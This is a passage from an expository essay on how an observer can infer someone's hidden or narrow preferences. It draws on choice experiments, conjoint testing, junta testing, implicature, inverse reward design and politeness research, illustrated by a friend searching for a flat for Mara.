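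Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments with headsets at the University of St Andrews. The five headsets had similar prices but different features, and subjects saw all 26 combinations of two or more. One group had to choose a headset every time, while the other could instead select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one combination for each subject, who made a final choice from it. One subject in four received the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred on that combination lost 1 pound of a 7-pound endowment in the first experiment and 50 pence of 8 pounds in the second. Winners who switched from one headset to another lost 4 pounds and 6 pounds respectively.

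After exclusions, the first experiment had 161 subjects and the second had 121. About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred on nearly half of the combinations. One subject's choices fit Gerasimou's model especially well. This subject chose headset v when it was offered with headsets w and y, and chose headset z when it was offered with the same two, but deferred when v and z were both on offer, as Schelling did with the encyclopedias.

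Across both experiments, for 81 percent of the subjects who deferred, a model with incomplete preferences explained their choices better than a model with complete preferences. Only 30 percent fit the incomplete-preference model without error. People who deferred also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness than those who didn't, at 0.435 against 0.360 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Forcing people to choose seemed to make them less consistent. In the pooled experiments, 57 percent of people who had to choose never contradicted themselves, compared with 71 percent of those who could defer. Part of this gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of simulated random choosers who would have passed the same test, which changed the figures to 57 and 61 percent. The gap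 was larger, 47 against 78 percent, among the third of subjects whom the questionnaire rated least decisive, but that comparison was not corrected for chance.

The first experiment also included five menus with a single headset. Deferring on these menus could only cost subjects money, yet 58 subjects did so at least once. They can't have been undecided between headsets, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. The second experiment had no single-headset menus, so it offered no way to identify such subjects. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences. If Mara asks for another week, her friend has some evidence that the two flats aren't equally good to her, but he should also find out whether she wants to see them again or just dislikes making decisions.

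### Letting people choose several options

People can express indecision by deferring, but to express a tie they need to be able to accept more than one option. In the first headset experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked subjects after each choice between two headsets whether they preferred the one they chose, found both equally good or had chosen for some other reason. If they said "equally good", the experimenters would pick one of the two at random. Subjects couldn't gain by falsely claiming a tie, but those who were indifferent also lost nothing by claiming a preference.

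In Gerasimou's (2026) *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, the main feature of the experiment was that participants could select several options from a menu. The forced and free treatments each had 141 participants, who made 50 decisions each. Those in the free treatment could also avoid or delay choosing at a small expected cost. The options were six pairs of gift cards for places such as supermarkets, coffee shops and a bookshop, with each pair worth 20 pounds in total. Each menu contained two, three or four of these pairs.

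One menu, drawn at random, determined what subjects received. Those who had selected everything on it got 2.40 pounds in cash and a pair of cards that the computer picked from it at random. Those who had selected only some of the options made a final choice from the whole menu. They kept 2.40 pounds if they chose something they had selected earlier, and 1.20 if they didn't. Those who had deferred got 2.10 pounds and then had to choose. Selecting everything was therefore risky for anyone who liked one option less than another, because the computer might pick the one they liked less.

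Gerasimou's results differ slightly between versions of the paper, and these figures come from the summary deposited with the data in May 2026, for the version published that year in *Games and Economic Behavior*. Utility maximisation or one of two models of incomplete preferences explained about 55 percent of subjects well, with utility maximisation the best explanation for 33 percent and incomplete preferences for 22 percent. The recovered preferences typically included ties, and the incomplete ones often showed the predicted distinction between ties and indecision.

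This is good evidence that indifference and indecision both occur, sometimes in the same person. But 45 percent of subjects didn't fit any of the models well, so we can't safely sort their selections into ties and indecision. Selecting two options is also ambiguous on its own. An undecided subject might select both to avoid the fee for deferring, and an indifferent subject might select only one because ticking a second box takes effort. Gerasimou's classification depends on the pattern across all 50 menus.

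Bouacida also let subjects select several options and found widespread indifference. But models that allowed for incomplete preferences or just noticeable differences explained no more of the choices than the classical model did. A model with complete preferences in which choices could depend on the menu explained 96 percent. How much indecision researchers find may therefore depend on the options, whether subjects can defer, and which other models the researchers consider.

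Mara's friend can also use multiple selection to find a tie-breaker, which he can't do by asking about rent. He could offer her a quiet and a noisy version of the same flat at the same rent, and say he will toss a coin if she accepts both. If quiet breaks ties for Mara, she has a reason to name only the quiet one.

### What random choice adds

Often the observer can't ask for a list of acceptable options but can watch the agent face the same choice many times. If Mara takes the garden flat half the time and the view flat half the time, she may find them equally good, but she could also be undecided and picking at random, or be curious, careless or in a changeable mood.

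Ok and Tserenjigmid work out which patterns of random choice could come from indifference alone. For a pattern to qualify, there must be a complete ranking of the options such that, on every menu, the agent sometimes chooses each of the top-ranked options and never chooses any other. Their three examples fit the case of Mara's flats well.

If an agent picks x and y equally often and always takes either over z, indifference between x and y is a natural explanation. An agent that takes x over y 99 times in 100 also passes the test, because the test considers only whether an option is ever chosen. But in that case, a strict preference for x with an occasional mistake seems much more likely.

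The remaining example shows why an even split doesn't prove a tie. Let x be the garden flat, y the view flat at 900 euros and z the view flat at 920. Mara splits her choices evenly between x and y, and evenly between x and z, but always takes y over z. If both even splits were ties, y and z would be equally good to her, but she prefers the cheaper one. Indecision between the garden and the view explains all three results. Her friend would have missed this if he had watched only one pair.

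What we can infer from an even split also depends on why the agent's choices vary. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider a person who usually takes the best option but sometimes tries others, and tries better ones at least as often as worse ones. In their model of this person, an even split between two options implies indifference, but in their model of indecision it doesn't. Passing the test for indifference is also little evidence of indifference if the agent takes each option on every menu at least some of the time, as in the error model used earlier for Mara. An agent like that always passes, because total indifference is consistent with any choices.

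In 1959, Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned that treating every inconsistency as a tie "would probably make indifference all-pervasive" (quoted in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*, 2024). In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2025), Dohmen and Gerasimou showed subjects the same 15 menus of lotteries repeatedly, without feedback, and tested whether each person's behaviour as a whole was consistent with utility theory, allowing for ties. Under this stricter approach, a reversal counts as a tie only if that tie also fits the person's other choices.

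Some people choose randomly on purpose. In experiments by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, subjects who were asked the same question several times gave different answers, and they were often willing to pay a small amount to have the choice made at random. Indifference can't explain the payment, because a person who finds two options equally good gains nothing from randomizing between them. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl let subjects leave the choice between two bets to a random device, and half did so more than once. In a follow-up, about half of these subjects were never willing to pay for the device, and about a third always were.

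Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that Cettolin and Riedl took the first pattern as consistent with indecision and the second as consistent with a liking for randomness. A liking for randomness may be less common than it looks. Adeney (2026) found in *Motivating Mixtures* that fewer than 15 percent of observations were consistent with convex preferences, the usual way to model a strict liking for mixtures.

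An observer needs many choices to tell a tie from a small preference with errors, even if those are the only two possibilities. In the error model used earlier, a preference worth 20 euros a month leads Mara to take the better flat about 55 times in 100. The observer needs about 1,100 choices to distinguish this from an exact 50:50 split with at most a one in twenty chance of mistaking either one for the other. A true tie might not produce an even split, since Mara might always take the first flat on the list.

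### From tied pairs to a null attribute

These designs classify pairs of whole options, so finding that someone is indifferent between two headsets or two pairs of gift cards doesn't show which features matter to that person. A tie can depend on an attribute the agent says is irrelevant. The broad Mara, who values quiet at 40 euros, is indifferent between two flats with the same commute, a noisy one at 900 euros and a quiet one at 940. If noise didn't matter to her, she would prefer the cheaper, noisy flat.

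To learn about noise, her friend needs ties between flats that differ only in noise. Even a hundred ties between gardens and views, or between flats that differ in six ways at once, wouldn't replace these. He also has to rule out indecision as the reason for each tie, because a person who can't decide how much quiet is worth doesn't treat it as null.

Even a tie between two flats that differ only in noise applies only to the levels tested. Noise may still matter in combination with something else, such as a bedroom facing the street. If six other attributes have three levels each, a friend who makes no further assumptions would have to check all 729 combinations.

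He can avoid most of this work by assuming that each attribute adds a fixed amount to a flat's value, as in the formula for u. A single exact tie between a quiet and a noisy version of the same flat then implies that w is zero everywhere. But this conclusion depends on the assumption as much as on the tie, and many more ties in similar flats would do little to test the assumption. He would learn more from a few flats where noise is most likely to matter, such as one with a bedroom directly above the bar.

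## Tests designed to find undeclared preferences

Mara's friend can test her claim that only rent and commute matter by describing pairs of flats that are about equally good on rent and commute combined but differ in other ways.

### Matched pairs

The simplest design is the matched pair, two flats that are equal on the named attributes and differ on one unnamed attribute. As in the earlier test of quiet, Mara's friend asks her to choose between the flats twice, raising the rent of a different one by a euro a month each time, to see whether the attribute is worth more than that to her. He needs 40 questions to test twenty unnamed attributes with two levels each.

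Changing one thing at a time makes the answers easy to interpret, because nothing else could have changed the agent's choice. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) give this as one reason modellers like to change one input at a time when they check what affects a model's output. Saltelli and colleagues consider the method inadequate unless the model is linear, because it leaves most combinations of inputs untried.

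Mara minds a high floor only if the building has no lift. If her friend starts from a ground-floor flat with a lift and changes one attribute at a time, he never shows her a high flat without a lift. Ten attributes with two levels each make 1,024 possible flats, but changing one attribute at a time from a fixed starting point covers only 11. For ten inputs that vary continuously, Saltelli and colleagues calculate that this method leaves over 99.75 percent of the space unexplored.

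He could repeat the matched pairs from many randomly chosen starting flats. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015), a review of experiments for finding the few inputs that matter, describes a method of this kind. One version averages the sizes of the effects and ignores their signs, because a change that makes some flats better and others worse may have an average effect close to zero. The drawback for Mara is that each new starting flat adds 40 questions.

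### Changing many attributes together

At the other extreme, her friend could offer a flat that is better in all twenty unnamed respects for one euro more. If she turns it down, all twenty improvements together are worth at most a euro to her. Her refusal also shows that no smaller combination of them is worth more than that, at that rent and commute, as long as he knows which level of each attribute she would prefer and no improvement ever makes a flat worse. Doctors used similar reasoning when they pooled blood samples to find the few people with a disease. If she takes the more expensive flat, he can split the attributes in half, test each half, and keep splitting until he finds the ones that led her to choose it.

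Often he won't know which level she would like better. Suppose Mara would pay 40 euros for quiet and 40 euros to avoid the landlord's furniture. If he compares a quiet, furnished flat with a noisy, unfurnished one, the two effects cancel, and she takes the cheaper flat as if neither mattered. Woods and Lewis explain that early versions of group testing assumed that all effects had the same sign so that they would not cancel. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) advises against a single test of all the factors when the signs are unclear, because effects may cancel.

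A factorial design varies several attributes at once, in different combinations, so that an analyst can separate their effects. For four attributes with two levels each, a full factorial contains all 16 possible flats. Eight are enough to estimate the four effects if combinations of three or more attributes have no extra effect of their own. To choose the eight, her friend codes the two levels of each attribute as +1 and −1 and keeps only the flats in which the fourth code equals the product of the other three. Four of these flats are quiet and four are noisy, and two in each group are furnished, so quiet and furniture no longer vary together.

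If the four attributes are noise, furniture, floor and lift, testing only these eight flats can't separate the joint effect of floor and lift from the joint effect of noise and furniture. Statisticians call such effects aliased. A popular 12-run design covers 11 attributes, but it partly mixes each attribute's effect with the joint effects of the 45 pairs of other attributes. Designs like this work best when only a few attributes matter, but Mara's friend is still trying to find out whether that is the case.

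He can avoid choosing a fraction in advance by tossing a coin for every attribute of every flat. The attributes then vary independently, and every combination can occur. Political scientists use this approach in conjoint experiments, where respondents choose between two profiles with randomly assigned attributes. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) shows how to estimate the average effect of each attribute from such choices without a model of how people combine them.

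But opposite effects can still cancel out in an average. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, re-examined an experiment in which 1,396 Americans each chose one hypothetical immigrant from each of five pairs. The original analysis had found little evidence that respondents penalised Mexicans. Ham and colleagues asked more broadly whether it mattered in any way if an immigrant came from Mexico or from Europe.

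Their test keeps the respondents' choices and all the other attributes fixed, and redraws the attribute of interest many times by the same random procedure the experimenters used. Each time, a computer measures how strongly the redrawn attribute is associated with the choices, alone and in combination with other attributes. If the attribute made no difference to anyone, the association in the real data should look like those in the redrawn data. The probability of an association at least as strong as the real one arising by chance was 0.042. The test based on average effects gave a probability of 0.27.

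They found a similar result for the gender of congressional candidates, using choices by 1,583 respondents. Their test gave a probability of about 0.03, compared with about 0.9 for the average effect and 0.40 for a version that also allowed for the candidate's party. These results are evidence that some respondents took origin and gender into account, but they don't show how many did so or how much these traits mattered to them.

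### Fifty-nine pairs

Mara's friend can give both flats in each pair the same commute, make one a euro cheaper, and toss a coin for each unnamed attribute of each flat. He also varies the commute and the general level of rent from pair to pair, in case something matters to her only in expensive or remote flats. If her preferences are narrow, she takes the cheaper flat every time.

Suppose instead that hidden preferences would lead her to take the more expensive flat in at least 5 percent of such pairs. The chance that she takes the cheaper flat is then at most 0.95 in any one pair, and at most 0.95 to the power 59, or 0.0485, in 59 pairs in a row. With 58 pairs the maximum chance is 0.051, so 59 is the smallest number of pairs that brings it below 5 percent.

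Engineers use the same calculation. In quality control, 59 samples without a failure give 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of a population conforms to its specification (Jose, 2023). Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, describe a nuclear safety rule that requires as few as 59 runs of a computer model. For other numbers of trials, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended an approximation to surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper 95 percent limit on its risk is about 3/n. To lower the limit for Mara to 1 percent, her friend would need 299 pairs.

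The table gives some preferences that Mara might have without mentioning them. Except in the last row, each attribute has two equally likely levels.

| Hidden preference | Pairs in which she takes the dearer flat | Chance that 59 pairs contain no such choice |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet is worth 40 euros | 25% | less than 1 in a million |
| Quiet is worth 40 euros, and so is avoiding furniture | 31% | less than 1 in a million |
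| Twenty attributes are worth 90 cents each | 32% | less than 1 in a million |
| She avoids high floors without a lift | 19% | about 1 in 200,000 |
| She avoids one combination of five features | 3% | 16% |
| She avoids flats above a bar, which are 1 in 100 | 1% | 56% |

The third row shows an advantage of random pairs over matched pairs. If each of twenty attributes is worth 90 cents, none alone outweighs a euro, so Mara would take the cheaper flat in all 40 matched pairs. Together the attributes are worth 18 euros, and in random pairs they often change which flat she chooses.

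The last two rows show that the 5 percent refers only to the flats her friend draws. He will probably miss a strong dislike that applies to one flat in a hundred. Since he sets the options, he can put half the flats above a bar, which would raise the share in the last row to 25 percent. But he first has to suspect that the bar matters to her, and the coin tosses don't help him test attributes he left off his list.

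### When Mara makes mistakes

The calculation assumes that Mara always picks the flat she prefers. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, measured how far people fall short of this. They repeated eight published conjoint studies and asked the first question again a few moments later, with the left and right profiles swapped. Respondents chose the same profile 73.0 to 80.7 percent of the time, depending on the study.

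If people err with probability τ, independently each time, two answers to the same question agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 1 − 2τ(1 − τ). If answers agree 75 percent of the time, about 15 percent of them are errors. At that rate, even if Mara's preferences were perfectly narrow, she would get through 59 pairs without an exception only about once in 15,000 attempts. With an error rate of 1 percent, she would still make at least one exception in 45 percent of attempts.

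A one-euro gap may also make errors more likely. In the error model used earlier, the odds depend on the difference in value, so the narrow Mara would take the flat that is a euro cheaper only slightly more than half the time. Clayton and colleagues found that reliability hardly depended on how similar the two profiles were, but their profiles usually differed in several ways that respondents might care about. Here, the one-euro gap is the only difference that matters to the narrow Mara. If she overlooks it, her friend could raise the gap to 10 euros, but he would then miss any hidden preference worth less than that.

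Random errors weaken the evidence from a perfect run less than the evidence from an imperfect one. If Mara is equally likely to err whichever flat she prefers, and her hidden preferences decide fewer than half the pairs, errors make exceptions more likely. So choosing the cheaper flat fifty-nine times in a row would still be good evidence for her claim. The greater danger is that she looks only at the rents because she is bored. Her run would then be perfect even if she would care about the noise once she moved in.

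When there are exceptions, counting them may not help much. Suppose Mara's friend knows that she errs 15 percent of the time. If her preferences are narrow, she takes the more expensive flat in 15 percent of pairs, and if hidden preferences would decide 5 percent of pairs, she takes it in 18.5 percent. He would need about 1,200 pairs to tell these cases apart with at most a one in twenty chance of error either way.

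Where the exceptions fall can show whether Mara also values quiet. In about 15 of the 59 pairs, the more expensive flat is quiet and the cheaper one noisy. With 15 percent errors, the narrow Mara takes the more expensive flat in about two of those pairs, and a Mara who values quiet at 40 euros takes it in about 13. The test by Ham and colleagues uses this kind of information and doesn't require her friend to know the error rate. But if he tests twenty attributes separately at a one in twenty threshold, on average one will pass by luck, so he should test them jointly or ask for stronger evidence.

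### A bound in place of zero

No finite record of choices can prove that w is exactly zero, even if Mara takes the cheaper flat in every pair. She would make the same choices if quiet were worth 50 cents to her and she had no other hidden preferences.

Her friend gets a bound, which is fairly strong if each attribute adds a fixed amount to a flat's value. Suppose quiet is worth more than a euro to Mara. In a quarter of the pairs, the dearer flat is quiet and the cheaper one noisy. In at least half of those, the other unnamed attributes favour the dearer flat or cancel out, because he draws both flats in the same way. Mara therefore has at least a one in eight chance of taking the dearer flat in each pair, and the chance that she never takes it in 59 pairs is at most about 1 in 2,600. The same argument works for any other attribute on his list with two equally likely levels.

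The bound holds only for the range of flats he tried. If attributes can matter in combination, he can say only that hidden preferences worth more than a euro rarely determine the choice between flats like those he sampled.

### When the agent doesn't say which few things matter

Suppose Mara had said that only two things matter to her, but not which two. Her friend wouldn't know to balance rent and commute. Computer scientists study a similar problem called junta testing. A function of n inputs is a k-junta if its output depends on at most k of them. The tester chooses inputs and observes the outputs to determine whether a function is a k-junta.

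No tester could rule out an input variable that matters in only one case out of billions, so the task allows for small deviations. A function is ε-far from being a k-junta if it disagrees with every k-junta on at least a fraction ε of possible inputs. The tester must, with probability at least two thirds, accept any k-junta and reject any function that is ε-far from being one. It may accept or reject any other function.

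Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, proved that the number of queries need be no more than a constant times k/ε + k log k. The inputs can have any finite number of levels, provided the tester draws them independently. Blais's method, applied to flats, would work as follows:

1. Sort the attributes at random into a large number of groups.
2. Describe a random flat and ask whether Mara would take it over some fixed comparison flat. Then redraw every attribute that isn't in a group already known to matter, and ask again.
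3. If her answer changes, at least one redrawn attribute matters. Find a group that contains one by switching half of the groups back, asking again, and continuing to halve.
4. Set that group aside and return to step 2. Reject the claim on finding more than k such groups, and accept it if 12(k + 1)/ε rounds pass without that happening.

The method never rejects a true k-junta, since k attributes can't lie in more than k groups. The bound doesn't depend on n, the number of attributes, because if a function is ε-far from every k-junta, redrawing all but k of its inputs changes the output with probability at least ε, however many inputs there are. The number of rounds therefore depends only on k and ε. The number of groups also depends only on k and ε, and it limits how many questions the search needs. Blais proves that sorting the attributes into groups rarely hides much of their influence.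 For two attributes and an ε of 5 percent, the method takes at most about 1,730 questions, whether flats have 20 attributes or 20,000.

This number can't be made to grow much more slowly with k. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) cites a proof that any tester needs at least on the order of k log k queries. But if Mara names the two attributes, her friend can hold them fixed and redraw only the others. Fifty-nine rounds of two questions would then be enough for 95 percent confidence, up from two thirds.

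These results are about functions, and the computer scientists do not extrapolate them to preferences. One difficulty is that a small weight rarely changes a yes-or-no answer. Suppose rents are spread evenly over a range of 1,000 euros and quiet is worth 40 euros to Mara. Noise then affects her answer for only about 4 percent of flats, those close in value to the comparison flat. A rule that ignored noise would be wrong for half of those, or 2 percent of all flats, so a tester with an ε of 5 percent could accept her claim. Junta testing suits attributes that often change an answer, and the one-euro pairs are better at finding small weights.

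Errors cause more trouble here than in the 59 pairs, because a few wrong answers can make irrelevant groups appear to matter. Her friend could repeat each question and take the majority answer, but with 15 percent errors a majority of nine is still wrong about once in 180 times, and he would be asking about 15,000 questions. The problem is also harder if he wants to accept preferences that are only nearly narrow. According to *Efficient Non-Adaptive Quantum Algorithms for Tolerant Junta Testing* (2025), the number of queries in the best known method for that task grows faster than any power of k.

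Blais's tester must also be free to ask about any combination, including flats that no builder could produce. If Mara's friend sees only her answers about flats that happen to come on the market, the number of samples needed grows with the number of attributes, n, though only logarithmically when k is fixed. Beretta, Harms and Koch proved this in *Testing Juntas Optimally with Samples* (2025), and also showed that such a tester needs as many samples as it would take to identify the relevant attributes. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) gives a method for which the number of questions doesn't depend on n, even when the tester judges distance by an unknown distribution, such as the flats on a real market, as long as the tester can still ask about any flat.

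Finally, unlike a mathematical function, Mara might change when someone tests her. After a dozen pairs with rents one euro apart, she may guess what her friend is doing and pick the cheaper flat to keep her word. None of the 9,472 respondents in the surveys by Clayton and colleagues reported noticing that a question had come up twice, but recognising a repeated question is different from guessing the purpose of a whole series. Her friend could hide the purpose by mixing in pairs with larger differences in rent and commute. He could also agree to arrange a viewing of one of the flats she picks, chosen at random, so that picking a noisy flat to prove a point could mean spending an afternoon viewing it.

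## What a short list of wants implies, and why a speaker may keep it short

Mara's friend could skip some of these questions if he knew how much to infer from her original statement that only rent and commuting time mattered to her. How much he can infer depends on which flats she was picturing when she said it and whether she had any reason to leave things out.

### What a cooperative speaker leaves unsaid

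Suppose Mara just wants to be helpful. If she mentions only rent and commuting time, her friend will probably conclude that noise doesn't matter much to her. The philosopher Paul Grice explained conclusions of this kind, which he called implicatures, in 1975. He assumed that speakers cooperate, and one of his rules for them, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the conversation requires. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "some of the apples are red." Listeners take this to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

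In a simple model, Mara is equally likely to be narrow, caring only about rent and commuting, or broad, caring about quiet too. She says either "rent and commuting" or "rent, commuting and quiet". A listener who takes words literally learns nothing from the short list, since it is true in either case, but the longer list would convince him that she is broad. Mara chooses each true list in proportion to the probability it would lead this listener to assign to the truth about her. She therefore uses the longer list twice as often as the short one if she is broad, and always uses the short one if she is narrow. A friend who knows this and hears the short list should raise the probability that she is narrow from 50 to 75 percent.

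That increase depends on the broad Mara knowing that quiet matters to her and thinking it worth mentioning. If noise never crosses her mind, she gives the short list every time and the probability stays at 50 percent. Her friend also can't conclude anything about a third want if he asked only for the two most important things. A plain "no" to "does noise matter?" would be much better evidence than silence.

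Mara said "only", so the exclusion is part of her statement and not just her friend's inference. But people use words like "only" and "nothing" with a limited range in mind. Someone who looks into the fridge and says there is nothing to eat means that there is nothing in the fridge, not that the shop next door is empty. Similarly, Mara may not have been considering flats above bars when she said "only".

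### Other things equal, or other things as usual

Mara's friend might also take her to be stating two separate preferences, one for lower rents and one for shorter commutes. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright studied such preferences in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). They hold ceteris paribus, or other things being equal, so a preference for lower rents ranks two flats only if they are alike in everything but rent.

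Computer scientists use the same idea in conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. A CP-net has a table for each attribute showing which level the agent prefers, other things being equal. The preferred level may depend on other attributes, as when Mara prefers a low floor only in a building without a lift. To compare two flats, an observer looks for a series of single changes that leads from one to the other, each an improvement according to one of the tables. A noisy flat at 930 euros with a 40-minute commute improves if the commute falls to 30 minutes, and improves again if the rent falls to 900, so the last flat is better than the first.

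Suppose a quiet flat costs 930 euros and a noisy one costs 900, and both are 30 minutes from work. If Mara has given no rule for noise, no series of improvements connects the two flats, so her two preferences don't rank them. Those preferences are true of both the narrow Mara, who takes the noisy flat, and the broad Mara, who takes the quiet one. To claim narrow preferences, she would have to add a rule that noise is null, which leaving noise out of the network doesn't do.

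In everyday speech, people often mean something more like "other things as usual". Someone who says they would rather cycle than drive to work probably isn't thinking of days with black ice. On this reading, Mara's statement covers the sort of flat she expects to see. Noise may make no difference to her among those flats but still put her off a flat above a bar. Her friend could then ignore small differences in noise, but should ask her before booking a viewing above a bar.

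### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this looser reading into a method of inference. Their speaker is an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot. Engineers make mistakes, so the researchers treat the written function, which they call a proxy, as evidence about what the engineer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the engineer had in mind.

Their central assumption is that people tend to choose proxies that would lead to good results in those situations. In symbols,

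P(proxy | true goal, imagined situation) ∝ exp(β × true value of what the proxy leads to there)

where β measures how good the person is at choosing a proxy. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true goal.

In one example, Alice wants her robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. If the robot later meets lava and takes the function literally, it may drive straight in. But on the terrain Alice expected, a function that penalised lava would have produced the same route. The robot should therefore treat both functions as equally likely to be what she wants.

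The same calculation works for Mara. Suppose she pictured a noisy flat at 900 euros and a quiet one at 930, with the same commute, and was deciding whether to tell her friend that quiet was worth 40 euros to her. If she tells him, he takes the quiet flat for her. Otherwise, he takes the noisy one. By the earlier formula, the quiet flat is better by 0.1 for the broad Mara and worse by 0.3 for the narrow one. With β set at 10, the narrow Mara leaves quiet out 95 percent of the time and the broad Mara 27 percent. Her silence is therefore about 3.5 times as likely if she is the narrow Mara.

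If Mara pictured only quiet flats, her friend's choice among them would be the same whatever she said about noise. She would then leave quiet out half the time whether or not she cared about it, so her friend could learn nothing from her silence. It would therefore help her friend to know which flats she had looked at before she spoke.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The proxy was meant for maps that were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, but the test maps were 5 percent lava. The robot planned its route for the worst case among a sample of goals that fitted the proxy. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the proxy literally, even when it had no direct signal that a square contained lava. The task became much harder when the robot's information first passed through a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. The researchers picked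 the proxies themselves instead of using human participants, so the experiments don't show whether real omissions follow the formula.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a giant pot of gold. A friend that cautious would never show Mara a flat with a roof terrace, because she hadn't mentioned terraces. They suggest that the robot ask its designer follow-up questions, and Mara's friend can easily ask her.

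He could also ask her for several statements. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment, and the robot combines them, treating each as evidence about the environment it was written for. Mara might say what would decide her choice in a student district, in the old town, and near the station. If she mentions noise only for the station area, her friend has learned where her original statement stops applying.

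These models make different assumptions about what the true preferences can be. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true goals need not match the set of possible proxies, so Mara's real preferences may include attributes that no short statement would mention. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) goes further and assumes that the designer's true preferences are too complex to write down exactly. That may be reasonable for the goals people give to machines, but an observer who assumed the same about Mara could not conclude from any evidence that her short list is complete.

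### What people leave in their surroundings

People often forget to mention wishes that are already satisfied, like the heating in Mara's flats. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) look for such wishes in the surroundings a person has been living in. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase in the room. The vase is still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, which suggests she has been taking care not to break it.

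For each possible set of preferences, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state, assuming Alice usually follows her preferences but sometimes makes mistakes. It then picks the preferences under which the present state was most likely.

A simplified version shows why an intact vase is evidence of what Alice wants. Suppose she has crossed the room five times, and two equally short routes lead to the door, one of which goes straight through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she picks a route at random each time, and it survives with probability 1 in 32. If she does care, she always walks around it. An intact vase is therefore 32 times as likely if she cares. If the vase had stood in a corner she never passed, it would have survived either way, and we would have learned nothing about whether she cares.

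Shah and colleagues found the same limit in their experiments. A simulated robot using the algorithm avoided a vase and a toy train that Alice hadn't mentioned. It also harvested apples without being told to, because the basket had started out empty and now held two apples. But it broke a vase that stood far from Alice's route. Two simpler methods, which penalise certain changes to the environment, protected that vase but left the apples on the trees. In another environment, Alice had used one of two batteries to keep the train running. The algorithm concluded that she wanted a working train but also, questionably, that she didn't want batteries.

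Mara's friend could try this in the flat where she lives now. Suppose she has moved her bed from the large front bedroom to a small room at the back. If, on a busy street, half of people who mind noise would do that but only one in twenty of those who don't mind it would, the move favours the broad Mara, who minds noise, by ten to one. On a quiet street he would learn very little from it, for the same reason as with the distant vase. He also needs to know that Mara moved the bed herself and that the front room isn't damp.

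Shah and colleagues give their robot this kind of background knowledge: how the environment works, which features might matter and, in the main comparisons, where Alice started. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) reduce the background knowledge required by training models to work backwards from the present state. In a physics simulator, their algorithm reproduced a specific skill when given a single state from someone performing it well. Recovering a skill doesn't show that the performer cared about nothing else, though, and the method still needs surroundings that the person has had a chance to change.

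### Politeness

So far Mara has had no reason to hide anything, but people who are asked what they would like often want to seem easygoing. Peggy Liu and Kate Min studied this in a 2020 paper. In one study, which they describe in The Conversation, they approached pairs of people walking together on a university campus and randomly picked one to text the other a dinner invitation offering two specific restaurants. The inviters almost always told the researchers that they hoped for a definite choice rather than "either is fine". Many of those invited said they would be happy with anything, although the researchers learned separately that they had a preference.

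Liu and Min found the same mismatch for films and museums. In *Where Do You Want to Go for Dinner?*, a summary of the research with an interview, Korde and Langlois (2021) report that it also arose in groups and between people who hardly knew each other. Responders thought being open to anything made them more likeable, but people preferred to spend time with friends who stated a choice. The exception was when the person asking already had a strong preference and was glad to be free to follow it.

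Kim, Zwebner and colleagues (2023), in *You Must Have a Preference*, ran six studies of hypothetical and real joint decisions. According to a summary by Lanzrath and Holz (2023), in *Why Declaring Your Dinner Choice Matters*, people who heard "I have no preference" assumed that the speaker had one and was hiding it. They also assumed that it differed from their own, so they chose something they liked less. How close their relationship was made no difference.

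This suspicion isn't evidence that the speaker has a preference, since people may also doubt someone who truly has none. Mara's friend needs to know how much more often people without a preference say "either is fine" than people with one. If nearly everyone says it, he learns almost nothing from hearing it.

He also can't assume that people hold back their preferences about flats as they do about restaurants. Liu and Min say they studied fairly minor decisions and don't know whether the same is true of choosing a house. Mara will live in the flat and her friend won't, which gives her a good reason to be frank. But he is giving up his weekends to help, and she may not want to seem fussy.

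Liu and Min found that people could usually get a definite answer by adding "I don't like deciding!" to the invitation. In the interview with Lanzrath and Holz, Kim and colleagues suggest that people who really have no preference among the options should mention their general tastes or veto a few options. It might help for Mara's friend to ask which flats she would rather not see. Naming one to avoid may feel less demanding to her than asking for a quiet street, and if she vetoed the flat above the bar, he would learn that she wants quiet.

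### Bargaining

Mara has a financial reason to tell a landlord that she doesn't mind whether a flat is quiet. If he learns that she badly wants a quiet one, he may hold out for a higher rent.

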